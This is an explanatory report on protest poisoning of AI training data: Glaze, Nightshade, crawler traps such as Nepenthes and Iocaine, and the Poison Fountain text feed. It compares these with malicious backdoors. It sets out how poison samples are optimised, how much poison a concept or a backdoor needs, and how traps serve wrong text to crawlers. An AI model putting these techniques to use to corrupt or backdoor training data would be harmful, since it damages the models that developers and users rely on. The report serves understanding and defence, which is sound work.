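# Protest poisoning of AI training data and its effect on defences against malicious backdoors

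## What is protest poisoning, and how does it differ from a malicious backdoor?

Protest poisoning means altering or fabricating online content so that AI models trained on it without consent learn less or learn the wrong things. Artists make small changes to their images before posting them. Website owners serve generated nonsense, or fluent text containing errors, to the crawlers that collect training data. The practice took hold in 2023, when a group at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a program that disguises an artist's style from image generators. It has since spread to text and code.

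Like protest poisoning, a malicious backdoor can enter a model through its training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or an image pattern. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Developers who train on scraped material have to account for both protest poisoning and backdoors.

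### From web page to model

Suppose an illustrator publishes a page with some paragraphs on ink technique and a drawing of a dog. The drawing's alt text, a short description that browsers show if the picture fails to load, is "ink drawing of a dog". The words and the picture then take different routes into AI training data.

A crawler, a program that follows links and downloads what it finds, fetches the page. The illustrator can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages, and pass it through a curation pipeline, the sequence of filters that turns those pages into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. Software first extracts the main text and drops menus and advertisements. A classifier then identifies the language,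 rules discard pages whose form looks wrong, and a last step removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a trained classifier that scores each page for quality.

Filtering and deduplication remove most raw web documents before training. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, reports 184.9 billion raw documents. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion, before any selection for quality. For the open language model in *Olmo 3* (2025), developers began heuristic filtering with 252.6 billion documents, removed pages with heavy internal repetition or common spam phrases, and kept the most recent version from each cluster of duplicates. They then sorted the remainder by topic and quality so they could repeat the better documents in training. This repetition would presumably also increase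 the influence of a poisoned page that scored well.

The illustrator's page has a fair chance of getting through if it reads like ordinary prose and nobody has copied it, whether or not its advice about ink is correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that these pipelines use a document's surface quality as a proxy for sound content. The survival rate is the share of documents that pass a whole pipeline. Those documents are used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and each document slightly changes the model's internal numbers.

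Dataset builders collect the drawing together with its alt text. They remove unsafe pictures and duplicates, then check whether the words fit the picture. In *Z-Image* (2025), for example, a matching model scores each image against its alt text and the developers discard low-scoring pairs. They also trained a classifier to remove AI-generated images. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven filtering stages and two matching models. Builders discard even more of this data than they do of text. *MONET* (2026) starts with 2.9 billion raw pairs and ends with 103.8 million, some of them synthetic. Its builders also used other models to write new captions, so an image generator may learn from words the illustrator didn't write.

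During training, an image generator learns to associate words with visual features. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works* compares the result to an internal map on which related concepts lie close together. Image poison puts concepts in the wrong place on that map.

### What poison can aim at

A poison sample is a document, image or image-caption pair that someone makes to change what a model learns. The crudest aim is to lower the model's general quality, which takes a large number of samples. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on image classifiers in which such indiscriminate attacks needed to poison more than 20% of the training set, which is infeasible when the set holds hundreds of millions of images.

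Corrupting a single concept takes much less poisoned data, because the poison has to outweigh only the clean samples of that concept. Someone who wants a model to draw cats when asked for dogs, for example, can ignore the clean samples of everything except dogs. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used collection of 600 million captioned images, Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

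The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor. The attacker wants the model to behave normally unless a trigger appears, which sets off the planted response. This can again take only a small amount of poison. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough for language models of up to 13 billion parameters.

These aims overlap. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 unrelated concepts in one image generator, with 100 samples each, its images got worse even for untargeted prompts. A corrupted concept is also structured much like a backdoor, with a cue tied to a wrong output, except that the cue is a word people type every day.

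Image poison also differs in whether its caption is accurate. In *Meet Nightshade*, Shan, the lead author, gave Keegan a simple example of dirty-label poison, in which someone posts a picture of a cat and changes the alt text to "a picture of a dog". A filter that checks whether images match their captions has a good chance of catching this. In clean-label poison, a picture of a dog is correctly captioned "dog", but small changes to the pixels make the model's image-reading component register something close to a cat.

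The protest tools differ in what they target, but none of their makers describes planting a trigger. Glaze corrupts one concept, an artist's style, during fine-tuning, when a user trains an existing model further on a handful of that artist's pictures. Nightshade, from the same group, uses clean-label poison to corrupt a concept in the shared base model. (An image that either tool has altered is called a protected image.) A poisoned text feed such as Poison Fountain generates fluent but wrong text and code for websites to pass to crawlers, with the aim of lowering a model's general quality. A crawler trap such as Nepenthes feeds a crawler an endless set of generated pages. It mainly wastes the crawler's time and bandwidth, though any pages that survive curation would also count as low-grade poison.

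Coordinated false posts may not count as protest poisoning. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and an episode in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can pick up a false post when someone asks a question, so the episode is not evidence that the posts changed a trained model.

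### Who poisons, and why

The oldest motive is to protect an artist's style. The University of Chicago group's page on Glaze describes home users who fine-tune a model on one artist's work and then produce imitations under that artist's name. The harms it lists are lost commissions, reputations diluted by poor copies, and students who give up on art school. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, told Scientific American that potential clients had left her waiting list and used AI-generated images instead, often ones that resembled her work. She now runs each piece through Nightshade and then Glaze.

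In a statement reprinted by The American Genius, Nightshade's makers describe Glaze as a defensive tool for individuals and Nightshade as an offensive tool for artists "as a group". MediaNama (2024) reported that their stated goal is "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data. Creative Bloq quotes them as saying that trainers who honour opt-outs and robots.txt should see "minimal or zero impact". Ben Zhao, one of the group's leaders, said on a University of Chicago podcast that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". Shan told Keegan that even detection is a partial victory, since a company that filters out protected images has stopped training on them.

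The people behind the text tools are angrier. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Nepenthes's pseudonymous creator, Aaron B, says the tool can protect a site by burying its real pages among false ones, and can also waste AI companies' computing power. He calls it "sort of an art work" and an expression of rage at the state of the internet. Poison Fountain is hostile to the technology itself. Its website, which Futurism quoted, describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and continues: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

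Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts and identified 3,312 that described a concrete action against AI. In those posts they counted 465 mentions of Nightshade, 446 of Glaze, 64 of Poison Fountain and eight of Nepenthes. These counts are a weak guide to how much material each tool produces, because an artist alters images one at a time, while a single server can generate pages indefinitely.

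### Protest and malice compared

Protesters are open about their methods but less open about which samples they have poisoned. Shan and colleagues published their method and informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI beforehand. Aaron B released the code of Nepenthes, and Poison Fountain's developer announced 11 new versions on Reddit between February and June 2026. However, the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* advises artists not to label protected images, because trainers would then find and remove them. The group also keeps Glaze's source code closed to make the tool harder to defeat. Developers can still download Nightshade and test their defences against it. Someone planting a backdoor for gain has good reason to hide both the method and the samples.

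The need for coordinated samples distinguishes protest poisoning from malicious backdoors less clearly. Backdoor samples must be consistent because the model learns the planted response from repeated examples that pair the same trigger with the same behaviour. Nightshade also needs consistency, and its guide recommends changing every image of a concept in the same way, for example by shifting all cars towards cows. Poison Fountain instead generates a new document for each request, and 98.0% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique.

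Ordinary testing should expose most successful protest poison, because the model gives visibly wrong results, such as a cat when asked for a dog. Shan and colleagues tried more than 300 varied prompts per concept, such as "a blue dog", and the corruption showed in about nine cases out of ten. A general decline in quality should also lower benchmark scores if it is large enough, but for text this is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the output they collected. Such tests miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

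The last difference is intent. Most protesters want consent, payment or to be left alone, whereas someone who plants a malicious backdoor wants to control what a model does at a chosen moment. Poison Fountain is harder to classify. Its stated aim is to do damage, which is malicious in the everyday sense, but it plants no backdoor because its errors are meant to reach every user.

A filter has no access to any of this because its only input is the sample. Keegan asked Shan about a use that the Nightshade paper had suggested, in which an advertiser poisons images so that a request for "luxury cars" produces Teslas. If an artist and an advertiser ran the tool on the same picture with the same settings, the filter would receive the same kind of pixels from both. Some evidence of motive can come from provenance, the record of where a sample came from and who controlled it.

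### How to score a filter

Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of poison samples that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poison.

In a dataset of 10,000 captioned images, 100 of them poisoned, a detector with a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 47 poisoned images and miss 53. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 clean images, so its precision would be 47 out of 1,037, or about 4.5%. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose about 21 clean images for each poisoned one removed.

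Shan and colleagues measured these two rates when they ran a caption-matching filter on Nightshade images. The same kind of filter reached a recall of 89% on dirty-label poison. For the Nightshade images, they reported a precision of 63%, far above 4.5%, but at these rates precision is that high only if poison makes up roughly a quarter of the images tested. Precision falls as poison becomes rarer, and poison is likely to be very rare in a web crawl.

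Discarding images can also make a model worse. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), developers tried an extra filter on properties such as brightness, aspect ratio and watermarks. It kept 43% of 1.18 billion records. The resulting model was worse overall, and its score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, so they dropped the filter. This shows why developers hesitate to delete whatever looks suspicious, although the filter was not a poison detector.

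Protest poisoning still gives developers a reason to delete more training data, but this may or may not help against malicious backdoors. Stricter checks might remove backdoor samples along with the false code and the protected images. Or developers might tune their checks to the poison they can download and study, and those checks could then regularly miss another kind of harmful sample.

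## How do Glaze and Nightshade work?

An image generator converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, before learning from it. Two pictures that look alike to a person can have quite different features. Glaze and Nightshade both exploit this by searching for a small change to the pixels that causes a large change in the features.

### How an image generator represents a picture

A picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds almost 800,000 colour values. To avoid handling all of them, most image-generation systems use a feature extractor, a neural network that compresses the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called features. In the system that *Glaze* describes (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a generator reads a caption and predicts the features of the matching picture, and a decoder turns features back into pixels. Training adjusts the generator until its predictions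 come close to the extractor's features. When a user later types a prompt, the generator predicts features from the words alone and the decoder turns them into a picture.

Most of the published experiments use Stable Diffusion, an open model. During training, the software adds random noise to a picture's features, and the generator learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

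The generator therefore learns to connect the words "ink drawing of a dog" with the features the extractor produces, not with the pixels of the illustrator's drawing. If those features resemble a cat's, the generator will learn to connect the word "dog" with cats, even though the caption is accurate.

However, moving the features far enough is difficult. A face-recognition model needs only the information that identifies a person, but an image generator's features must preserve objects, positions, colours and style so that the decoder can rebuild the picture. Shan and colleagues tried Fawkes and LowKey, two older tools that people use to hide their photographs from face recognition. Both performed poorly against style imitation, even when the changes to the images were highly visible.

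### The optimisation behind both tools

Glaze and Nightshade solve the same problem, which in simplified notation is:

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture and δ (delta) is the change to its pixels, so x + δ is the protected image that the artist posts. The feature extractor is Φ (phi), and Φ(x + δ) gives the features of the protected image. The target picture, t, has the style or object that the model should learn instead, and Φ(t) gives its features. Dist is the distance between the two sets of features. The visible difference between the original and the protected image is |δ|, and p is the largest difference the artist will accept.

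Suppose features consisted of only two numbers. A dog drawing has the features (2, 7) and a picture of a cat has (8, 3), so they are about 7.2 apart. The program might find a change within the visual limit that moves the drawing's features to (7, 4), only 1.4 from the cat's. A person would still see a dog, but a model trained on the drawing would learn from features close to those of the cat.

To find δ, the program calculates how changing each pixel slightly would affect the distance, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. In the published tests, Glaze did this 500 times per picture, which took 1.2 minutes on a graphics card or 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. It measured visible difference with LPIPS, a score designed to approximate how different two pictures look to a person. Whenever the score exceeded p, the program added a penalty to the distance,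 which pushed the search back towards less visible changes.

A larger p lets the search change the image more but leaves more visible marks. At p = 0.05, more than 92% of the 1,156 artists Shan and colleagues surveyed were willing to post the protected image on their own website. Almost a third would accept 0.2, at which the changes are plainly visible. According to the University of Chicago page on Glaze, the marks show up most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, so they are more noticeable in a cartoon than in a thickly textured painting.

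The search resembles a 2017 demonstration that Mihai describes in *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*, in which students at MIT altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it guacamole. The students fooled a model that was already trained, whereas an artist has to influence a model that somebody else will train later, possibly with a different extractor. The artist's program computes δ with a publicly available extractor, so the protection depends on other extractors reacting similarly.

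This assumption held up reasonably well in the Glaze tests. More than 90% of the artists who judged the results still rated the protection as successful when the artist's extractor differed from the imitator's in design, or in both design and training data. However, all of these extractors date from 2022 or earlier, and all were autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress a picture and then rebuild it.

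### Glaze and the style of one artist

Glaze is meant to disrupt fine-tuning, a kind of training that needs as few as 20 of an artist's pictures and takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

Glaze has to change a picture's apparent style and leave everything else alone, but nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Impressionist style may lie mostly in colour, and cubist style mostly in shape. Glaze gets around this with style transfer, which repaints a picture in another style but keeps its subject and layout. For example, it might repaint the illustrator's dog as a Van Gogh oil painting, in the same pose. The repainted copy then serves as t in the formula. Because x and t differ mainly in style, the search concentrates its limited visible changes on style.

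A target style close to the artist's own would offer little protection. In the tests, Glaze compared the average features of an artist's work with those of 1,119 candidate styles, ranked the styles by distance, and chose one at random from the third quarter of the ranking. An artist gets the most protection by using the same target for every picture, because each picture then trains the model toward the same wrong style.

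A model fine-tuned on pictures altered by Glaze associates the artist's name with a blend of the real style and the target style. Even a partial shift towards the target can ruin an imitation, since Van Gogh's brushstrokes in the middle of a realistic portrait would make the copy unconvincing. This gives Glaze an advantage over tools that protect photos from face recognition, where a partial shift may leave the classifier's answer unchanged.

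Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the work of four living artists, who supplied unpublished pictures, and 195 historical painters. They fine-tuned two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, on each artist's pictures with the artist's name in the captions. Other artists then compared a selection of the imitations with the originals. When Stable Diffusion was trained on protected pictures by the living artists, 94.3% of raters called the protection successful or very successful, compared with 4.6% when the pictures were unprotected.

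These ratings measure whether imitation failed, which can happen without Glaze. DALL·E-mega was a weaker model, and even without Glaze, 31.9% of raters judged that its imitation of the living artists had been successfully prevented. The Stable Diffusion comparison is more informative because that model imitated unprotected art well.

Glaze also worked when only some of the training pictures were protected. With a quarter protected, 87.2% of raters still judged it successful. This helps artists who started using the tool after years of posting unprotected work. However, Glaze does not stop an imitator who collects only the older pictures, and it can do little for a style that the base model has already learned. The University of Chicago gives impressionism and popular kinds of anime as examples, and says that SDXL and SD3, two later versions of Stable Diffusion, already contain such styles.

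### Nightshade and a concept in the base model

Corrupting "dog" in a base model is a different task because protected images make up a much smaller share of the training set. An imitator may fine-tune on a few dozen pictures from one artist, but a base model learns about dogs from thousands or millions of unprotected pictures. Shan and colleagues found that Glaze's method needed about 800 samples to corrupt a concept, and they designed Nightshade to make each sample more effective.

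Nightshade makes its altered pictures consistent, so that their effects on the model add up. When altering dog pictures, for example, it uses typical pictures of a cat from an image generator as targets. Photographs of cats vary in breed, pose, lighting and background, so if each dog picture had a different cat photograph as its target, the samples would pull the model in slightly different directions and partly cancel out. Nightshade also starts from pictures whose captions are strongly about dogs, so that less of the effect goes to other words.

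Nightshade then applies the same formula, with a dog picture as x and a generated cat picture as t. Its target shows a different object, whereas Glaze's target is a repainted version of the same scene. The limit on visible changes still applies, so the poisoned image looks like a dog and its label appears correct (clean-label poison).

It is less certain that a model represents the altered dog as a cat. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined the changes that both tools make and found that these changes closely follow the content of the original picture. Protected images remained grouped by what they depicted, with subgroups for the type of protection. They concluded that the tools distort a picture's features without changing its meaning.

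That conclusion seems to conflict with the usual description of Nightshade, but both may be true. Martin and colleagues examined the internals of a model built to detect and remove protective changes, and an image generator's feature extractor may respond differently. Partial deformation could also do damage if hundreds of samples deform the features in the same direction.

### What the attack achieved

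Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade in 2023 on four models. They trained one from scratch on about a million image-caption pairs. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already trained, and the team trained them further on a mixture of clean pairs and poison samples, much as a developer might update a model with newly scraped material. The paper's main text gives the number of clean pairs in the further training as 100,000, but an appendix gives it as 50,000.

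With 50 poison samples for a concept, the attack made prompts for that concept produce the wrong kind of image 70 to 80% of the time. With 200 samples, it did so more than 84% of the time.

The 50 poison samples competed most directly with the clean pictures in the second round of training, rather than with the hundreds of millions of pictures originally used to train a model such as SDXL. If the second-round pictures had the same mix as LAION-Aesthetic, a concept named in 0.04% of captions would appear in about 40 of 100,000 clean pairs, or 20 of 50,000, so the poison samples would outnumber them. The attack still overrode what the model had learned about the concept in its original training, but this does not show that 50 samples scattered through the original dataset would have had the same effect.

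Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), an outside group, later reproduced the basic attack in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic images and varied the share of Nightshade samples. With Stable Diffusion's standard extractor, the attack worked even at low shares. In one example, the model drew a car instead of a cake.

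They then repeated the test with an extractor trained to give a picture nearly the same features before and after a small change. The attack mostly failed, even with 100 samples whose alterations were clearly visible. This supports the explanation that Nightshade relies on a small δ causing a large change in the features Φ produces. Their measure of the attack's success was rather loose, however, because it counted any image that matched its prompt poorly, whether or not the image resembled the intended substitute.

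### How much poison one concept needs

Shan and colleagues got a clearer measurement from the model they trained from scratch, because they controlled all of its training data. They varied the number of clean pictures of a concept and measured how many poison samples the attack needed. It needed about 2% of the concept's clean data, or one poison sample for every 50 clean pictures.

Such a low ratio is possible because the poison samples all push the model towards the same few typical cats, while clean pictures of dogs vary so much that each reinforces the general idea of a dog only weakly.

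The finding has very different consequences for rare and common concepts. The clean counts in the first and third rows are illustrative assumptions. The count in the middle row is 0.04% of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million captions, and few concepts appear in that many.

| Concept | Clean pictures | Poison samples at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, such as an obscure breed of dog | 5,000 (assumed) | 100 |
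| At the 0.04% level | 240,000 | 4,800 |
| Common, such as "dog" | 2,000,000 (assumed) | 40,000 |

One artist could produce 100 protected images of the obscure breed. For "dog", thousands of artists would have to cooperate and choose the same substitute. If half of them chose cats and half chose cows, their samples would be less consistent and they would probably need more.

Caption counts are also likely to understate the amount of clean data. A model can learn something about dogs from a picture captioned "poodle" even if the word "dog" never appears. The 2% applies to the data that a model trains on. If a developer's filters let protected images through at half the rate of clean ones, artists would have to post twice as many, 200 for the obscure breed and 80,000 for "dog".

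The largest uncertainty is whether the ratio stays at 2% for larger datasets, which nobody appears to have checked. The measurement comes from one model and about a million pairs, and a commercial dataset can be hundreds of times larger. The ratio could fall if large models learn faster from each sample, or rise if they have been trained on so many varied images of dogs that a consistent error has less effect.

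### Spread to other concepts and general collapse

Poisoning one word also affects related words. A generator represents "dog", "puppy" and "wolf" in similar ways, so a false association learned for one partly carries over to the others, and a user cannot avoid the damage simply by choosing a synonym. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the damage reached prompts for a dragon and for the work of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator, although neither prompt contained the poisoned phrase. The effect was weaker for prompts less related to the target.

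When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts, the model's output degraded generally. This shows that many narrow attacks can add up to a broad one, but it is poor evidence that a small amount of poison can ruin a whole model. At 100 samples per concept, the attack used 25,000 poison samples. If the researchers mixed these with the same clean set as in their other tests, poison made up 20% of the data in the second round of training, based on the clean set's size in the main text, or a third, based on its size in the appendix. Earlier indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers also worked at about that level.

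*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, offers an explanation. It treats training as the task of matching words with visual features. A few false pairs make this task slightly harder. With enough of them, the model can no longer find a consistent match and begins to connect meaningful prompts with meaningless features. Its images then become incoherent, even for concepts that nobody attacked.

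### What remains unknown about newer models

These results are for models that are now several years old. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main test model for Glaze, was the latest version in December 2022. The newer generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev have a substantially different design. They use a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to process words and image features together. They also learn through flow matching, which trains them to follow a path from noise to a finished picture.

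There appear to be no published tests of Glaze or Nightshade on either of the newer generators. The nearest evidence comes from *BlurGuard* (2025), which tests a different kind of protection. It compares several tools that alter a photograph so that AI software cannot edit it convincingly. Its own method outperformed the others on nearly every measure with both newer generators. Small pixel changes can therefore still disturb a recent model, but these tests involved no training, so they do not show whether a newer model would learn a false style or concept from protected images.

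Outside researchers have had trouble testing even the older combinations. Glaze's source code is closed, so *StyleGuard* (2025) used a reimplementation based on the published description, and this may not behave exactly like Glaze itself. *BridgePure* (2024) used the official Glaze 2.1, but applied it to only 20 paintings and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same model as in the original tests.

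Changing the extractor could weaken protection that artists have already applied. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) notes that tools of this kind assume a fixed model, and it cites work that neutralised existing protective changes by adapting the autoencoder. An artist who posted a protected image in 2023 used the extractors of that time and cannot update the copies that crawlers have already collected. A developer who trains a new extractor might unintentionally weaken some of that protection.

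A direct test would require training a current model from scratch several times with different amounts of poison. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training the original Stable Diffusion at about $600,000, which may explain why the only measurement so far comes from one small model.

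## How do crawler traps and poisoned text feeds work?

Glaze and Nightshade alter a picture before the artist posts it. With most of the text tools, the server generates each page only when a crawler requests it.

### Nepenthes

A crawler keeps a queue of web addresses. It downloads a page, adds any new links to the queue and moves on to the next address. An ordinary site has a limited number of pages, so the queue eventually runs out. Nepenthes, a crawler trap that Aaron B released in January 2025, removes that limit by generating pages. Each page contains dozens of links, all of which lead to more generated pages.

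Nepenthes generates each page when a crawler requests it. According to the project's description, quoted in OSNews' *Nepenthes a dangerous tarpit to trap LLM crawlers*, the content is random but repeatable. The same address always produces the same page, so it looks like an ordinary stored file to a returning crawler.

Nepenthes also responds slowly on purpose. The settings one site owner published in *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban* delay each page by 5 to 30 seconds. At an average of 17.5 seconds, a crawler that fetched one page at a time would need almost five hours for 1,000 pages. Another owner's account, *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), compares the software to Slowloris in reverse. It ties up visitors the way a Slowloris attack ties up a web server, by holding many connections open and sending data very slowly.

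The delay probably does little harm to a large crawler, which runs many downloads at once. Aaron B conceded this to 404 Media but argued that crawlers still consume resources while they go round in the trap. Slow responses also keep the crawler from overloading the owner's server.

### Nonsense from a Markov chain

An owner can fill the pages with text from a Markov chain, an old and very cheap way to generate sentences. The program reads a source text and counts which words follow each word. It then builds new text one word at a time, choosing each word at random in proportion to those counts:

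P(next word is b, given current word a) = times b follows a ÷ times any word follows a

Suppose the source text is: "The illustrator washes the brush in warm water. The dog sleeps in warm weather. The illustrator washes the dog on Sundays." The word "the" occurs five times. "Illustrator" follows it twice, "dog" twice and "brush" once, so the program chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. After "dog" it chooses "sleeps" or "on", and after "warm" it chooses "water" or "weather".

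One possible result is "The illustrator washes the dog sleeps in warm water." Every pair of neighbouring words occurs in the source. "The illustrator washes the dog" and "the dog sleeps in warm water" are both good English, but the whole sentence is nonsense. The program chose "sleeps" based only on "dog", so it ignored the verb already in the sentence. A chain that counts what follows each pair of words produces smoother text, but also copies longer stretches of its source. A language model also predicts the next word, but it uses far more of the preceding text, which is why its sentences are coherent.

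The owner chooses the source text. *Nepenthes tarpit* describes a chain trained on Homer's *Iliad*, and the owner with the 5-to-30-second delay chose James Joyce's *Ulysses*. A page from the public Nepenthes maze contains the fragment "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

Markov-chain text can score well on simple measures of vocabulary variety. Zhang and colleagues scored two sets of Nepenthes pages at 135 and 187, compared with 91 for real web text, because the generator rarely repeats a word. *Webmaster, it's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* describes replacing the Markov chain with a language model of 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards and can run on an ordinary web server.

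### Iocaine

Iocaine, also from January 2025, sits behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives all of a site's incoming requests and passes each one on. The proxy sends suspected crawlers to Iocaine and everyone else to the real site. With Nepenthes, the crawler has to follow a link that the site's owner has placed to the trap.

According to the documentation for iocaine 2.0.0, the software does not try to slow crawlers and is "purely about generating garbage". The documentation for version 2.4.0 instead emphasises reducing the load that crawlers place on a site.

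Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 pages with their own copy. The pages contained strings of words, titles, metadata and links into the maze, but no article text. Such a page gives a crawler plenty of links to follow, but a language model could learn even less from it than from the paragraphs in Nepenthes.

### Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare, a company that handles and filters traffic for many websites, introduced its own trap in March 2025. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that an open-source language model first produces a varied list of topics and then a page on each. Cloudflare stores these pages in advance so that generating them does not slow the site down. When Cloudflare detects a suspected scraper, it adds hidden links that lead to the stored pages. Human visitors and verified crawlers do not receive the links. Cloudflare's *AI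 Labyrinth*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, adds that the links carry "nofollow" tags, which mark them as links crawlers should not follow, so crawlers that respect the tags stay out.

The company did not want to add to misinformation on the internet, so the pages contain material that is "real and related to scientific facts" but has nothing to do with the site being crawled. A scraper visiting a bakery's website might, for instance, collect an accurate explanation of photosynthesis.

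Cloudflare says it aims to keep the pages accurate, but its announcement includes no test of accuracy and elsewhere describes the maze as "AI-generated nonsense". In *AI Data Poisoning* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a news report that calls the safeguard against misinformation unproven. If the pages are as accurate as intended, a model trained on them would learn accurate information from machine-written text. AI Labyrinth would then be a crawler trap but hardly a case of protest poisoning.

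Cloudflare also uses the maze to detect bots. It reasons that no person would follow four links into such a maze, so any visitor who does is almost certainly a bot. It uses these visits to improve bot detection for all its customers. It prefers this to simply blocking scrapers, because blocking alerts the operator, who then changes tactics.

Marcus Butler, who developed a related tool, wrote in a comment below Schneier's post that a single web server receives too little traffic to distinguish bots from people reliably, especially when a scraper sends only one or two requests from each internet address. Cloudflare can look for patterns across many sites.

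### What the traps cost

Zhang and colleagues tested a trap's effect by running a crawler on a local copy of Iocaine and on a control site made from real web text. The sites had the same page size and number of links per page, so the main difference was that the control site had a limited number of pages. The crawl of the control site ended after 395 requests. On Iocaine, the researchers stopped the crawler at a cap of 1,500 requests, with 5,053 addresses still in the queue.

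Each request removed one address from the queue and added an average of 4.37 new ones, so the queue grew and would have kept growing in a longer crawl. The crawler could finish only by reaching a limit of its own, such as a maximum number of pages per site. The test does not show what limits commercial crawlers have, or what the extra requests would cost their operators.

Aaron B told 404 Media that crawlers, even Google's, do not easily avoid traps like Nepenthes, and cited several million lines of server logs. A Hacker News user who claimed to run an AI company had written that such traps are easy to avoid. Later evidence favours Aaron B's view. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company, with a practically endless archive, that served a billion requests in five months. About 97% were for different addresses. Silvers attributed 248 million requests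 to Alibaba's Qwen, 151 million to OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million to Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

Large crawlers therefore keep fetching generated pages in huge numbers, at least when nothing slows them down. Silvers's site answered each request in about a hundredth of a second and did not throttle or block anyone, so the experiment does not show how these crawlers respond to Nepenthes's delays. It also does not show that any of the pages entered a training set, because a company may crawl for search as well as training and may discard most of what it downloads.

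Crawler traps can also strain their owners' servers. Traffic from Qwen overwhelmed Silvers's server at one point. vulpinecitrus.info's *One in every 2000 IPv4 visualizing DDoS AI web scrapers* reports that Iocaine spares the software behind the operator's real site, but that generating the garbage eventually overloaded the server's only processor. The operator concluded that some blocking was unavoidable. Butler's tool, Quixotic, reduces the load by scrambling a site's text once, when the owner publishes it, and then serving the result as ordinary files.

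### Poison Fountain

A website owner taking part in Poison Fountain sets up a web server to recognise crawlers and forward their requests to a central feed. The crawler then receives a newly generated document containing errors instead of the site's own content. Owners can also place links to the feed in their pages. Two other tools help distribute poisoned material: Miasma, a proxy that forwards crawlers to the feed, and Slopinator, which packages poisoned code as software projects and uploads them to GitHub.

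Futurism reported on 12 January 2026 that the service had launched the previous week, while Zhang and colleagues give December 2025. In an interview with The Register, quoted by Futurism, an unnamed participant defended the project by arguing that AI has spread too far for anyone to stop and that "what's left is weapons". The participant also said that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but nobody appears to have confirmed this.

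Others may be involved, but the public side of the project depends heavily on one developer, who operates the feed and created its Reddit community in February 2026. This person wrote 53.6% of the community's posts with a known author and 22.9% of its comments. Each of the generator's 11 new versions took effect at every participating site without any action by the owners, so a filter that an AI developer built around the February output could have been out of date by March. All these sites would also lose their supply of text if the feed's operator shut it down.

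The project aims to send out one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to an April 2026 blog post that bubbles.town reposted. One well-connected server could sustain that rate, which is about 93 megabits a second; Silvers's site peaked at 1.5 gigabits a second before compression. But the goal measures what the feed sends out, and a crawler's operator may discard most of it.

### How much of the output is wrong?

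Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses and excluded 29 that were mixed or unreadable. The rest were split roughly evenly between code and text. Of 50 text documents they sampled, 41 resembled technical documentation and seven resembled news. The code had a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in a large collection of real source code.

Three team members then checked 322 documents by hand for four kinds of defect. Two of the four kinds concern an API, the set of functions that software offers to other programs.

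| Kind of defect | Example from the feed | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent API | Code that imports "JSONRPCErrorError" | The real name is "JSONRPCError" |
| Misuse of a real API | Code that saves an empty value when data is present | Two branches are the wrong way round |
| False factual claim | A report on a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros" | There is no such team |
| Broken logic | "serves success, your not your comfort" | The words are out of order |

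By majority vote, the annotators found at least one defect in 219 documents (68.0%). The rate was similar for code (66.5%) and text (69.6%). Broken logic was the most common defect overall, appearing in 56.7% of the code documents and 62.7% of the text documents. The annotators also found misuse of a real API in 57.9% of the code documents and false factual claims in 41.8% of the text documents.

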